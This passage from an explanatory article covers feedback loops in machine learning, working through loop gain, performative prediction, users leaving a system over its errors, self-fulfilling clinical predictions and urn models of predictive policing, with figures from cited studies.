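# Risks of positive feedback in learning systems: amplified bias, delayed signals and over-optimised metrics

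## What positive feedback is and when a loop runs away

A machine-learning system is in a feedback loop when its outputs affect the data, rewards or measurements from which it later learns. For instance, a video site predicts which clips a visitor will watch, puts those clips at the top of the page, records what the visitor watches, and trains its next model on that record. The record reflects both the visitor's taste and the page layout the site chose.

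Loops like this carry three risks. A small bias can grow or become permanent, wrong or late signals can destabilise learning, and a system can raise the score that guides its training while what its designers wanted the score to measure gets worse. The engineering term "positive feedback" describes the first risk well, the second only in part, and the third hardly at all.

A model is a mathematical construct that turns input into a prediction, such as a number, a category or the next word of a sentence. A training procedure uses examples, called training data, to set the model's internal numbers, called parameters. A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that a learning system uses to choose its actions or answers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward is the number that scores the result of an action. The learning rate is the size of the step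 a learner takes in response to each signal. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, training takes too long if the rate is too low and often fails to converge if it is too high. Retraining means fitting a model again on data that include what happened after its release.

A learning system has a feedback loop only if its output changes its own later input, so retraining alone does not create one. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review from January 2026, likewise counts a loop only where predictions change the environment and thereby the input to later training. Google's *Production ML systems*, a lesson for engineers, describes a model without a loop. The model detects smiles in photographs, and its operators regularly retrain it on a stock-photo database that updates every month, but its predictions do not affect the photographs. A loop can also run through somebody else's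 model. In another of Google's examples, a buggy trading model buys a share and drives up its price, a second model treats the price as evidence of value and trades on it, and those trades come back to the first model as market data.

Positive feedback reinforces a deviation. When a model recommends novels based on their sales figures, its recommendations increase those novels' sales, which makes it more likely to recommend them again. Negative feedback opposes a deviation. If a forecast of heavy beach traffic keeps people at home, the roads are clearer than predicted.

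### One loop in numbers

The simplest loop that shows all the relevant behaviour has one quantity and one line of arithmetic:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

Let x be the number of minutes by which the video site overestimates a clip's natural watch time, which is how long people would watch it if its place on the page had no influence. In each round of retraining, a fault in the player logs u = 1 extra minute that nobody watched. The site also promotes clips with high predictions, so a fraction g of the previous overestimate comes back as real viewing. The number g is the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a small deviation.

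With a gain of 0.8, each round keeps 80% of the previous overestimate and adds another minute, so the overestimate grows from 1 minute to 1.8, then 2.44. The total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, which approaches 5 minutes. At equilibrium the overestimate x no longer changes, so x = g·x + u, where g is the gain and u is the constant push added each round. This gives x = u/(1−g), so gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 multiply a constant push by 2, 5 and 20.

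| Loop gain g | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 4.46 | 4.94 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.95 | 2.85 | 8.03 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | never |
| 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 26.0 | 187 | never |
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −1.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.24 | −2.36 | −17.0 | never |

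At a gain of exactly 1, the overestimate grows by a minute every round without limit, and above 1 it grows by a larger amount each round. At −0.5, the loop reduces the push to two thirds of its size. At −1.2, each correction overshoots by more than the last, so the system's swings keep widening. A gain just below 1 can also mislead, because the loop settles slowly. At 0.95, the overestimate has reached less than two thirds of its final size after 20 rounds, so anyone who measured the bias then would badly underestimate its eventual size.

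A system is stable if it returns to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. In this loop, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by g, so the loop is stable exactly when g is between −1 and 1. In a stable positive loop, a single mistake fades, but a standing bias is amplified. At a gain of 0.8, one false minute logged once shrinks to about 0.11 minutes after ten rounds, while the same false minute logged every round builds up towards five minutes.

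Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, finds the same recursion in a watch-time predictor retrained by least squares on outcomes that depend partly on quality and partly on the model's own influence. The next model equals α times the quality plus β times the current model, so β is the loop gain. Suppose 10% of a click comes from the quality of the item and 90% from its display rank. The model then settles at 0.1/(1−0.9) times the quality, which is the quality itself, but it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error.

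Hardt also shows that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can make a loop with a gain above 1 converge. The penalty divides the gain by 1+δ, where δ is the penalty's strength, so a gain of 1.5 with δ = 1 becomes 0.75. The penalty distorts the predicted levels but preserves the ranking of the items if the model influences all of them equally.

This reassurance has two limits. First, retraining recovers whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, and that includes a constant recording fault as well as quality. At a gain of 0.9, the false minute recorded by the player becomes ten. Second, the model's influence is rarely equal across items, and Hardt's formula allows a different gain for each. A clip with a quality term of 1 and a gain of 0.5 settles at 2, while a clip with a quality term of 0.8 and a gain of 0.8 settles at 4. The worse clip ranks higher even though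 the loop is stable.

### Why the sign does not settle the matter

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a system with positive feedback can be stable and one with negative feedback can be unstable, although people tend to assume otherwise. They prefer to ask whether a system converges, and to what.

Real quantities have ceilings, so growth from positive feedback eventually stops. Engineers say that a system saturates when it reaches its ceiling. Suppose x is now the percentage of visitors who find a clip on their front page, with a gain of 1.2 and a push of one percentage point per round. The clip reaches every visitor in round 17, and its share can't grow past 100%. If the share then drops to 95%, the next round returns it to 100%. The loop has run away and then become stable at the extreme. Designers of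 signal amplifiers use this combination of runaway growth and saturation on purpose.

Negative feedback can fail to settle even without a ceiling or other complication, as the row for −1.2 shows. The beach forecast is a plausible case. Google describes a cycle in which a forecast of a large crowd keeps people away, the resulting small crowd leads to a forecast of a small one, and that forecast brings people back. Whether the cycle dies out depends on how strongly people react. The swings fade if a forecast 10% too high leads to one 5% too low, but grow if it leads to one 12% too low.

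The loop above is stable at every gain between 0 and 1, yet Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems. They are probably defining feedback differently. Some quantities, such as a model's parameters between updates, stay the same unless something changes them. For these, it is natural to count only the change the loop adds as feedback: x(t+1) = x(t) + k·x(t). The loop gain is then 1+k, so any positive k produces runaway growth. A negative k is a correction, and it shrinks x towards zero as long as k stays above −2. This limit is the reason for the warning about high learning rates. A learner that removes half its error at each step has k = −0.5 and converges on the answer, while one that corrects by 220% of the error has k = −2.2, a loop gain of −1.2, and diverges.

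Real models have many parameters instead of one x, so theorists look for a single number that bounds the gain in every direction. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, restate the standard result, which Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved in 2020. Their number, ρ, is the product of two sensitivities divided by the curvature of the training loss, which is how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. The first sensitivity is how far the data move when the model changes, and the second is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move. After each round of retraining, the distance between any two starting models is at most ρ times what it was before. If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single model. If ρ is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, though a particular loop may still converge.

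The guarantee also assumes that a small change in the model makes only a small change in the data. Farina and Perdomo call such restrictions "patently false in practice". For example, if a physician treats every patient above a fixed risk score, a tiny change in the prediction can determine whether a patient is treated, and so sharply change the patient's outcome. A stable model may then not exist. Farina and Perdomo's solution is to let the operator draw at random from several models. Some mixture is always stable, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced.

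### The other meanings of "positive"

Positive feedback means praise in ordinary speech and a reward in reinforcement learning. In classification, the positive class is whatever a test looks for, such as a tumour in Google's glossary example. Researchers also sometimes treat "positive" as meaning "good". Pagan and colleagues, for example, cite a survey that applies the term "negative feedback" to a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so raises reoffending. An engineer would call that loop positive because it reinforces itself, and only the engineering sense is relevant to whether a loop runs away. The alternative names "reinforcing" and "balancing" avoid the confusion.

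The senses of "positive feedback" can coincide. *Training, learning and inference* (2026) reports experiments in which correct rewards, concentrated on one skill, formed a reinforcing loop that strengthened that skill and eroded the others. When all the reward went to a single skill, that skill's share of the model's internal support (the paper's own measure) was 9.67 percentage points larger than under balanced rewards, and accuracy on the other skills was 39.06 points lower. Spreading later rewards more evenly led to a substantial recovery in all twelve repetitions of the experiment, and the favoured skill survived.

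Reinforcing loops also drive much useful learning. A better translation system, for example, attracts more users, whose corrections improve it further. *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) describes this with an equation for large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, that learn from data they helped to produce. The rate of improvement is proportional to p − l, where p is the quality of the data that a pipeline built around the model can generate and l is the quality of the model's direct output. In one version of the equation, the pipeline's data are better than the model's own output once the model is above a critical capability, so training improves the model and each improvement leads to more. Below that level the pipeline's data are worse, and the same positive feedback makes the model deteriorate further and further. In another version, the pipeline's advantage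 shrinks as the model improves, and capability settles at the critical point. Whether the equation predicts open-ended growth therefore depends on how the pipeline's advantage changes with the model's capability, which has to be measured.

### How the three risks relate to positive feedback

Of the three risks, amplified bias is the closest to textbook positive feedback. Bias here means a systematic gap, either between the truth and what a system records or predicts, or between how it treats different groups. When a system records too much of something and acts on that record, its actions produce more records of the same kind. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto study a loop in which a model's outputs end up in the training data of later models. They find that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether those outputs behave like samples from the original training data. Not all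 amplified bias comes from feedback, though, because a model can show more bias than its training data before any of its outputs have fed back. Where there is a loop, a gain below 1 amplifies bias only up to a limit. Pagan and colleagues count five routes by which a decision can reach later data, and the gain may differ between them.

Wrong signals and late signals belong to one risk because both corrupt the feedback a learner gets on its performance, but they work differently. A wrong signal sets off positive feedback when the learner uses its own mistaken output as its next target, which reinforces the error. A label that a clerk mistyped does not start this loop, and more data will dilute it. Late signals cause harm in loops designed to have negative feedback. In an unfamiliar shower, for example, you turn the tap because the water is cold, feel no change, turn it further, and then get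 scalded. Each turn was in the right direction when it was due, but its effect came late. How much delay a learner can tolerate depends on the size of its steps.

Of the three risks, over-optimisation fits the definition of positive feedback least well. A proxy is a measurable quantity pursued in place of the real objective, and over-optimisation means continuing to improve the proxy past the point where the real objective starts to get worse. This can happen without a feedback loop through the world. Suppose a fixed program scores essays and gives some credit for length. If you generate a thousand essays and keep the one with the highest score, it may well be long and empty, even though no data changed and nothing fed back. Training against such a score does contain an inner loop, in which scores change the parameters, which change the outputs and therefore the next scores. But that loop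 is corrective, and it works as intended by closing the gap to the highest score available. The problem is that the score differs from the real objective. This is the subject of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Positive feedback arises when pursuing a measure changes the people or records behind it. Google gives the example of a model that ranks universities partly by how low their admission rates are. Suppose a university admits 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, or 20%. If a high rank attracts 2,500 more applications and the university still admits 2,000 students, its admission rate falls to 16% and its rank rises again, even though its teaching hasn't changed.

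## How a model's decisions change its later data

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, lends to those who score well enough, and retrains the model each year on its own records. The bank's decisions can affect those records in five ways. Pagan and colleagues classified these after reviewing 24 papers on feedback loops in automated decisions, and named each one after the part of the process that the decision changes.

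| Path | What the bank's decisions change | Example | Bias affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who applies | A group that the bank often refuses stops applying | Representation |
| Individual | What people are like | A loan pays for a van, and the borrower's business grows | Historical |
| Feature | What the bank records about them | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score | Measurement |
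| Outcome | What happens to them | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Measurement |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training set | The bank sees repayments only from people to whom it lent | Representation |

Representation bias means that the data do not reflect the population the bank uses the model on. Measurement bias means that a recorded quantity, such as a credit score, tracks what it stands for less closely for some people than for others. Historical bias remains even in accurate data, because earlier unfair decisions have left real differences between the groups.

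Several paths can operate at once, and the bank's records may not show which. A default caused by a high interest rate looks the same on file as one that would have happened at any rate. An applicant who opens extra credit lines to improve a score, but is no more able to repay, acts on the feature path. Paying off debts may raise the score by the same amount, though it acts on the individual path. On the ML model path, errors can last because the bank never sees the repayments that a wrongly refused applicant would have made, much as police record few crimes in districts they do not patrol.

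Pagan and colleagues simulated each path on an online platform that decides which of its 1,000 users to show a particular item. On a scale from 0 to 1, interest in the item averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. In the sampling version, a user who doesn't get the item leaves and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer is more likely to belong to group 1 the larger that group already is. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed at that level.

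Pagan and colleagues find it hard to call this feedback positive or negative, because there was no initial bias against group 2 to amplify, even though the result looks like a runaway loop. A rough calculation supports their view. The platform keeps people whose interest is above about 0.5. Given the spread of interests in the simulation, that is 91% of group 1 and 9% of group 2. If newcomers came equally from both groups, this filter alone would leave about 91 members of group 2 among the 1,000 users. The replacement rule also favours the larger group, but the filter probably causes most of the fall in group 2's numbers.

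The feature loop helped group 2. The two groups were equally interested in the item, but the platform's record of past clicks at first understated group 2's interest by 0.2. Recommendations brought in new, accurate data, and the gap had closed after 50,000 steps. The outcome loop didn't produce such accurate data, because showing the item raised the chance of a click by 20% and withholding it lowered the chance by as much. The retrained model predicted clicks well, but it overstated group 1's interest by about 0.2 and understated group 2's by about the same. When the platform learned only from users who had been shown the item, its error soon vanished for group 1 but lasted far longer for group 2, because few people in group 2 saw the item.

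### Users who leave because of errors

Training a speech recogniser to minimise its average error tends to leave it worst at accents that are rare in its data. If people with those accents give up on it, the next model has even fewer of their recordings to learn from. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call this disparity amplification. They describe each group of users with one equation:

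users next round = users now × ν(error) + new users

The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's error rises.

Their smallest example shows how two groups of equal size can become unequal. Everyone in one group has the value −1, and everyone in the other has +1. The system outputs a single number, chosen to minimise the average squared error, so the number is always the average of its current users' values. A fraction e^(−error) of each group stays. While the groups are the same size, the number is 0, everyone has an error of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

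If one group has slightly more users and the other slightly fewer, 37% of the extra users stay. The average also moves towards the larger group, which lowers that group's error and raises the other's, and this adds twice that number to the surplus. The loop gain is therefore 3/e, or about 1.10, so a surplus of 10 users becomes 11 in the next round. The general test derived by Hashimoto and colleagues also shows that an equal split is unstable, because the sensitivity of the groups' errors to a change in the mix of users is 4, above the limit of about 3.4 set by the retention function. With absolute error instead of squared error, the system outputs the median, which jumps all the way to whichever group is larger, and no retention function can make an equal split stable.

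In a larger simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues trained a classifier on two groups that each gained 1,000 new users per round and lost users in proportion to its error rate. One rule would have served both groups well, but the best rule for either group was right only half the time for the other. When chance gave one group slightly fewer samples, the classifier shifted towards the other, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data came from the smaller group. According to the equation, a group with 1,000 arrivals per round levels off at 2,000 users if its error rate is 50%, and at 50,000 if it is 2%.

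Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst average error over many possible reweightings of the data. In practice it gives extra weight to the examples with the largest errors, so the operator does not need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation it kept accuracy at about 80%.

To test the remedy on people, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten autocomplete systems from a corpus of 366,361 tweets. They set the share of tweets in African-American English at five levels from 10% to 90%, and trained one system by each of the two methods at each level. They recruited 1,000 crowd workers, 50 for each pairing of a system with one of two dialects. Each worker retyped ten tweets, rated the experience from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change. Among minority users,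 the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0. Their retention rose from 70% to 85%, but the majority fared slightly worse.

The survey supports the link between a system's training data and people's willingness to stay, but it is weaker evidence for the feedback loop. No one left, the workers were copying other people's tweets, and the changes over time came from the equation. The remedy is also limited because a cluster of corrupted or malicious examples can look just like a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

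### The condition for retraining to settle

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a more general theory that covers all five paths. In this theory, a prediction is performative when it influences the outcome it is about. A single object, D(θ), represents the distribution of data that appears after an operator deploys a model with parameters θ. The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, however often the operator has used it before, so it leaves out the slow build-up of users in the retention model.

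The strength of the influence is the sensitivity, ε. A loop is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the models' parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The slope of the loss with respect to the parameters must also change by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the parameters, and the curvature of the loss must be at least γ everywhere. The loop gain is then at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged.

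The bank gives a simple worked case. Let θ be the percentage of borrowers it expects to default, and let μ be the percentage who would default if the prediction had no influence. The bank charges more when it expects more defaults, and each predicted percentage point causes ε points of real default. The mean of the data is then μ + εθ. Under squared error the best prediction is the mean of the latest data, so

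θ(t+1) = μ + ε·θ(t)

This equation has the same form as the video site's, with ε as the loop gain and μ as the constant push, so retraining settles at μ/(1−ε) if ε is below 1. The general condition also requires ε to be below 1, because β and γ are equal for this loss. With μ = 6% and ε = 0.4, the predictions rise from 6% to 8.4%, 9.36% and 9.74%, approaching 10%. At 10%, the model is exactly right on average, but the bank's own pricing causes four of the ten percentage points.

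In this case, no other prediction would have a lower error, because the model changes the mean of the data but not their spread. In general, though, a stable model need not have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. There are two equally likely signals. For one, the chance of heads is ½ + μ + εθ and the forecast is ½ + θ. For the other, the chance is ½ − μ − εθ and the forecast is ½ − θ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1−ε), but the model with the lowest squared error has θ = μ/(1−2ε).

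With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model forecasts heads with 77% probability and the coin lands heads 77% of the time, giving an average squared error of 0.179. The optimal model, which is optimal only in the sense that it has the lowest possible prediction error, forecasts 90%. The coin then lands heads 80% of the time, and the error falls to 0.170. The exaggerated forecast has a lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A bank that tried to minimise prediction error could likewise reduce it by overstating the risk of doubtful borrowers, which would make them more certain to default. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, for suitably smooth losses, the stable and optimal models are close together when ε is small.

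Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, in which applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε, the strength of the model's influence on the data, was small, and failed to settle when it was large. A version that took one small learning step per round also settled at small values of ε, although none of the values tested met the theoretical condition for settling. The conditions are therefore stricter than necessary for a typical loop. They are still needed for a general guarantee, because for each condition the researchers built an example in which it is not met and retraining never settles. In one example, the loss has no curvature and the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however weak its influence on the data.

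### What newer work adds

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that when ρ is above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which computer scientists regard as intractable in the worst case. This holds even when ρ is barely above 1, the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model, although particular loops may still be easy to solve.

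When decisions depend on a sharp cut-off, there may be no single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off get extra help, and graduation rates jump at that cut-off. In an extreme version with a cut-off of one half, every student who gets help graduates and no one else does. If the model predicts a chance above one half, the school gives no help and nobody graduates. If it predicts one half or less, everyone gets help and graduates. A school that retrains only on the latest results will therefore alternate between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

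If the model is instead retrained on all the results so far, the predictions starting from 0 run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach one half. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version of this. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, then a model drawn at random from all those used so far is stable to within regret divided by T, however people respond to the predictions. For losses with enough curvature, retraining on the full history meets this condition, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly as log(T)/T. Gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, has the same guarantee for such losses.

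The result also shows that a stable forecast can still lead to poor outcomes. In the extreme school example, the forecast settles near one half while the school keeps switching between helping everyone and helping no one. No fixed prediction would have had lower error on the resulting data, but half the students still miss out on help that would have worked.

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove that retraining on data from several earlier rounds converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest round alone. They also measured faster convergence on several benchmarks.

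Data that the model cannot influence also help stabilise the loop. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study a mixture in which a share α of the data comes from outside the loop, which multiplies the bound on the loop gain by 1−α. Suppose the bank's ε is 1.2, so that its predicted default rate keeps rising with each retraining. If the model does not affect the interest rates of a quarter of its borrowers, the gain falls to 0.9 and retraining converges. But if those borrowers default at the same underlying 6%, it converges to a ruinous default rate of 60%.

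Outside data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. In the bank example, if the default rate of the unaffected borrowers rises by one point, the stable prediction rises by 2.5 points. In simulations based on credit data from 30,000 people, Lee and Zrnic found that a larger share of outside data helped retraining stay close to the stable model when the outside group stayed the same, but had the opposite effect when the group changed at random every round.

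### When a prediction decides a patient's treatment

In medicine, a wrong prediction can come true because it changes the patient's care. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the clinician therefore offers palliative care instead of treatment, the patient may die and the prediction will be recorded as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with 31,269 intensive-care records from one American medical centre, in which about 10% of patients died. In the simulation, only wrong predictions of death changed later records, because patients who would die despite treatment died whatever the model predicted.

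The simulated models started with a false positive rate of 20%, so they predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would survive. If 100 of 1,000 patients would die, that is 180 of the 900 survivors. If clinicians follow every prediction, the next training set contains 280 deaths instead of 100, and the retrained model predicts death for more patients like those 180. Adam and colleagues found that the false positive rate kept rising with further updates. They reset the alarm threshold after each update to restore the 20% rate, but they had to calculate the threshold partly from the corrupted records. Leaving the threshold fixed made the problem worse.

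AUC, a common quality measure, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. For a logistic regression model, AUC stayed steady while false alarms multiplied, because more patients crossed the threshold but their ranking hardly changed.

Updating on only the newest batch of data raised the false positive rate fastest, and including the original training data slowed the rise. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst choices, although earlier research had found it the best way to adapt to a change in the hospital's record system. In another test, a model not updated since 1997 ranked patients less accurately than one updated on clean data, but more accurately than one updated on data that its own decisions had changed.

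Adam and colleagues found that sceptical clinicians slowed the feedback loop in simulations. The simulations tested fixed levels of trust in the model, from 50% to 90%, and trust that fell as the model's false positive rate rose. Adjustable trust worked for one type of model. It failed for another because the simulated clinicians judged the model by its errors on the original training data, and those errors fell as the alarm threshold rose. Adam and colleagues also doubt that clinicians would accept randomised decisions, since two similar patients could then get different predictions. The same objection applies to Farina and Perdomo's mixtures of models.

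Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the results fit that description. With full trust in the model, 180 of every 900 patients who should have survived would die, and a hospital would surely notice. The simulation shows how such a loop would work and which updates would strengthen it, but it does not estimate how common these loops are in hospitals.

Acting on a prediction can also make later data misleading. If a warning of sepsis leads to treatment that works, the records link the same warning signs to a good outcome, and a model retrained on them may stop giving the warning. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation study from Mount Sinai in which retraining could improve a model at first and then degrade it further for this kind of reason. Other models can be affected too, because preventing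 sepsis prevents some deaths and so distorts the data for any later model that predicts death.

In the bank's equation, this corresponds to a negative ε. Suppose 30% of a certain kind of patient would develop sepsis without extra care, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough extra care to lower the real risk by half a point. A prediction of 30% then leads to an observed rate of 15%. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, which leads to an observed rate of 22.5%, and with further retraining the predictions settle at 20%. The model then matches the records but understates the untreated risk by a third, and clinicians need the untreated risk to decide whether to treat.

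Accurate predictions are weak evidence that a clinical model is safe to use. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can harm patients even if it ranks them well by risk or predicts their risks accurately. They argue that hospitals should judge these models by how they affect treatment decisions and patients' health.

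## Predictive policing as a test of whether loops entrench bias

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that a police force can send patrols there. The patrols record the crimes they come across, and those records may go into the next forecast. An old habit of patrolling certain streets could therefore make crime appear to be concentrated there. Researchers have proved results about simplified versions of this loop, simulated it with real crime records and looked for parts of it in working police forces. The effect looks most dramatic in the proofs, and the evidence from working forces is the least clear.

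### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, asked what would have happened if police in Oakland, California, had used predictive policing software to find drug crime. They chose drug crime because a public-health survey can be used to estimate drug use independently of the police. They built a synthetic population, a set of invented residents that matches the city's demographics, and used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use roughly followed population across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

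They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. The algorithm comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. For each square it predicts a crime rate at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate and the tᵢ are the times of earlier recorded crimes there. Each recorded crime immediately raises the forecast by θω, and this increase decays at rate ω. Over all future time, one recorded crime adds θ expected crimes. The formula doesn't include the race of residents. Nor does it include where officers have been, so heavy crime and heavy policing look the same in it.

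The algorithm would have targeted Black residents with patrols at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The software reproduced a pattern already in its data, without any feedback. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime in each targeted square, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The predicted gap between targeted and other squares then grew wider than it did without the extra crimes.

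The 20% increase was an assumption. It also seems to limit the distortion, since a square targeted every day would end up with at most 1.2 times its original count. The simulation shows that the algorithm responds to extra discoveries, but not how strong a real feedback loop would be.

### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out how far the loop goes in a model city with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in A and one black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in. An area's chance of being patrolled therefore equals its share of the recorded crimes, and only the patrolled area can add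 to the records. This is the ML model path of the previous section. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer discovers crime at exactly the true local rate.

Suppose first that the rate is 10% in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. If the first discovery happens to be in A, then A has two thirds of the balls and patrols, so the next discovery is twice as likely to be in A as in B. In general, if A's share of the balls is p, each day adds a red ball (for A) with probability 0.1·p and a black ball (for B) with probability 0.1·(1−p). On average, a share p of the new balls is red, so A's expected share stays at p. The loop gain is exactly 1, so nothing pulls the shares back towards the equal split that would match the true rates.

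Each new ball matters less as the urn fills, so the shares settle, but at a random value. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that A's final share is a draw from a beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. With 600 red and 400 black, A's share almost always ends between 57% and 63%. An area that the police over-recorded in the past therefore keeps its extra patrols permanently, even though both areas have the same amount of crime. An officer who chose an area each day by tossing a fair coin would have learnt that the rates were equal.

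Now suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. A patrol in B is then 1.1 times as likely to discover a crime, so when a ball is added, the odds that it is black are 1.1 times the odds in the urn. If the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are black. If B already has 90% of the balls, 90.8% of new ones are black. The black share is always slightly higher among new balls than in the urn, so B's share tends to rise towards 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B ends up with all the patrols with probability 1 whenever its rate is higher, however small the difference.

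That is a statement about the very long run, longer than any police force will wait. If we ignore chance, the number of red balls grows as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. If A and B started with equal records, A would still get a third of the patrols when B's record had grown to 2,048 times its original length.

The urn converges faster when the areas differ more and when old records are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues also filled the urn with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed per round, because PredPol discounts old records. The busiest area started with 609 recorded incidents and the second busiest with 379, and their estimated rates of drug crime were 3.69 and 2.82 a day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the busiest area, which had 56.7% of the two areas' estimated drug crime. The same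 happened when they paired the busiest area with one that had nearly two thirds as much estimated drug crime but only 7 recorded incidents.

### When residents report crimes too

Most police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Let w_d be the weight of discovered crimes in the data and w_r the weight of reported ones, with the two adding up to 1. Let d and r be the rates of discovery and reporting in each area. If A gets a share x of the patrols, an average day adds this much to each side of the urn:

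A: x·w_d·d_A + w_r·r_A

B: (1−x)·w_d·d_B + w_r·r_B

The urn is at rest when A's share of the new balls equals x. Write Δ for w_d(d_B − d_A), the weighted difference in discovery, and R for w_r(r_A + r_B), the total weight of reports. The condition becomes

Δx² − (Δ + R)x + w_r·r_A = 0

and the stable solution is the paper's equation 2:

x = ν − √(ν² − w_r·r_A/Δ), where ν = ½ + R/(2Δ)

If the rates are again 10% in A and 11% in B, for both discovery and reporting, and the two kinds of record have equal weight, then Δ = 0.005, R = 0.105 and ν = 11. A's share of patrols is therefore x = 11 − √(121 − 10), or about 46%, compared with its true share of crime of 10/21, or about 48%. With a weight of 0.9 on discovery, ν falls to 1.67 and A gets about 38% of patrols.

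| Weight on discovered crime | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0% |

The pattern follows from the loop gain, which is the number of percentage points of extra records produced by one extra percentage point of patrols. When the two areas have nearly the same rates, discoveries make up w_d of every 2 − w_d units added to the urn, so the gain is w_d/(2 − w_d). It is a third at equal weights, 0.82 at a weight of 0.9, and 1 when the records contain only discoveries. If patrols were split evenly, 47.6% of recorded crime would be in A, 2.4 points short of half. A gain of a third multiplies that shortfall by 1.5, to 3.6 points, which gives the 46.4% in the table.

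Reports from residents therefore turn a runaway loop into one that settles, though not at the right place. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error disappears only if the system more or less ignores discoveries or if the areas hardly differ, in which case the forecasts are of little use. They are right, but the size of the error also matters. At equal weights, equation 2 gives Oakland's busiest area 60% of the patrols instead of 56.7%. A police force might reasonably consider that error small if the reports themselves were accurate.

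### Discounting discoveries where patrols are frequent

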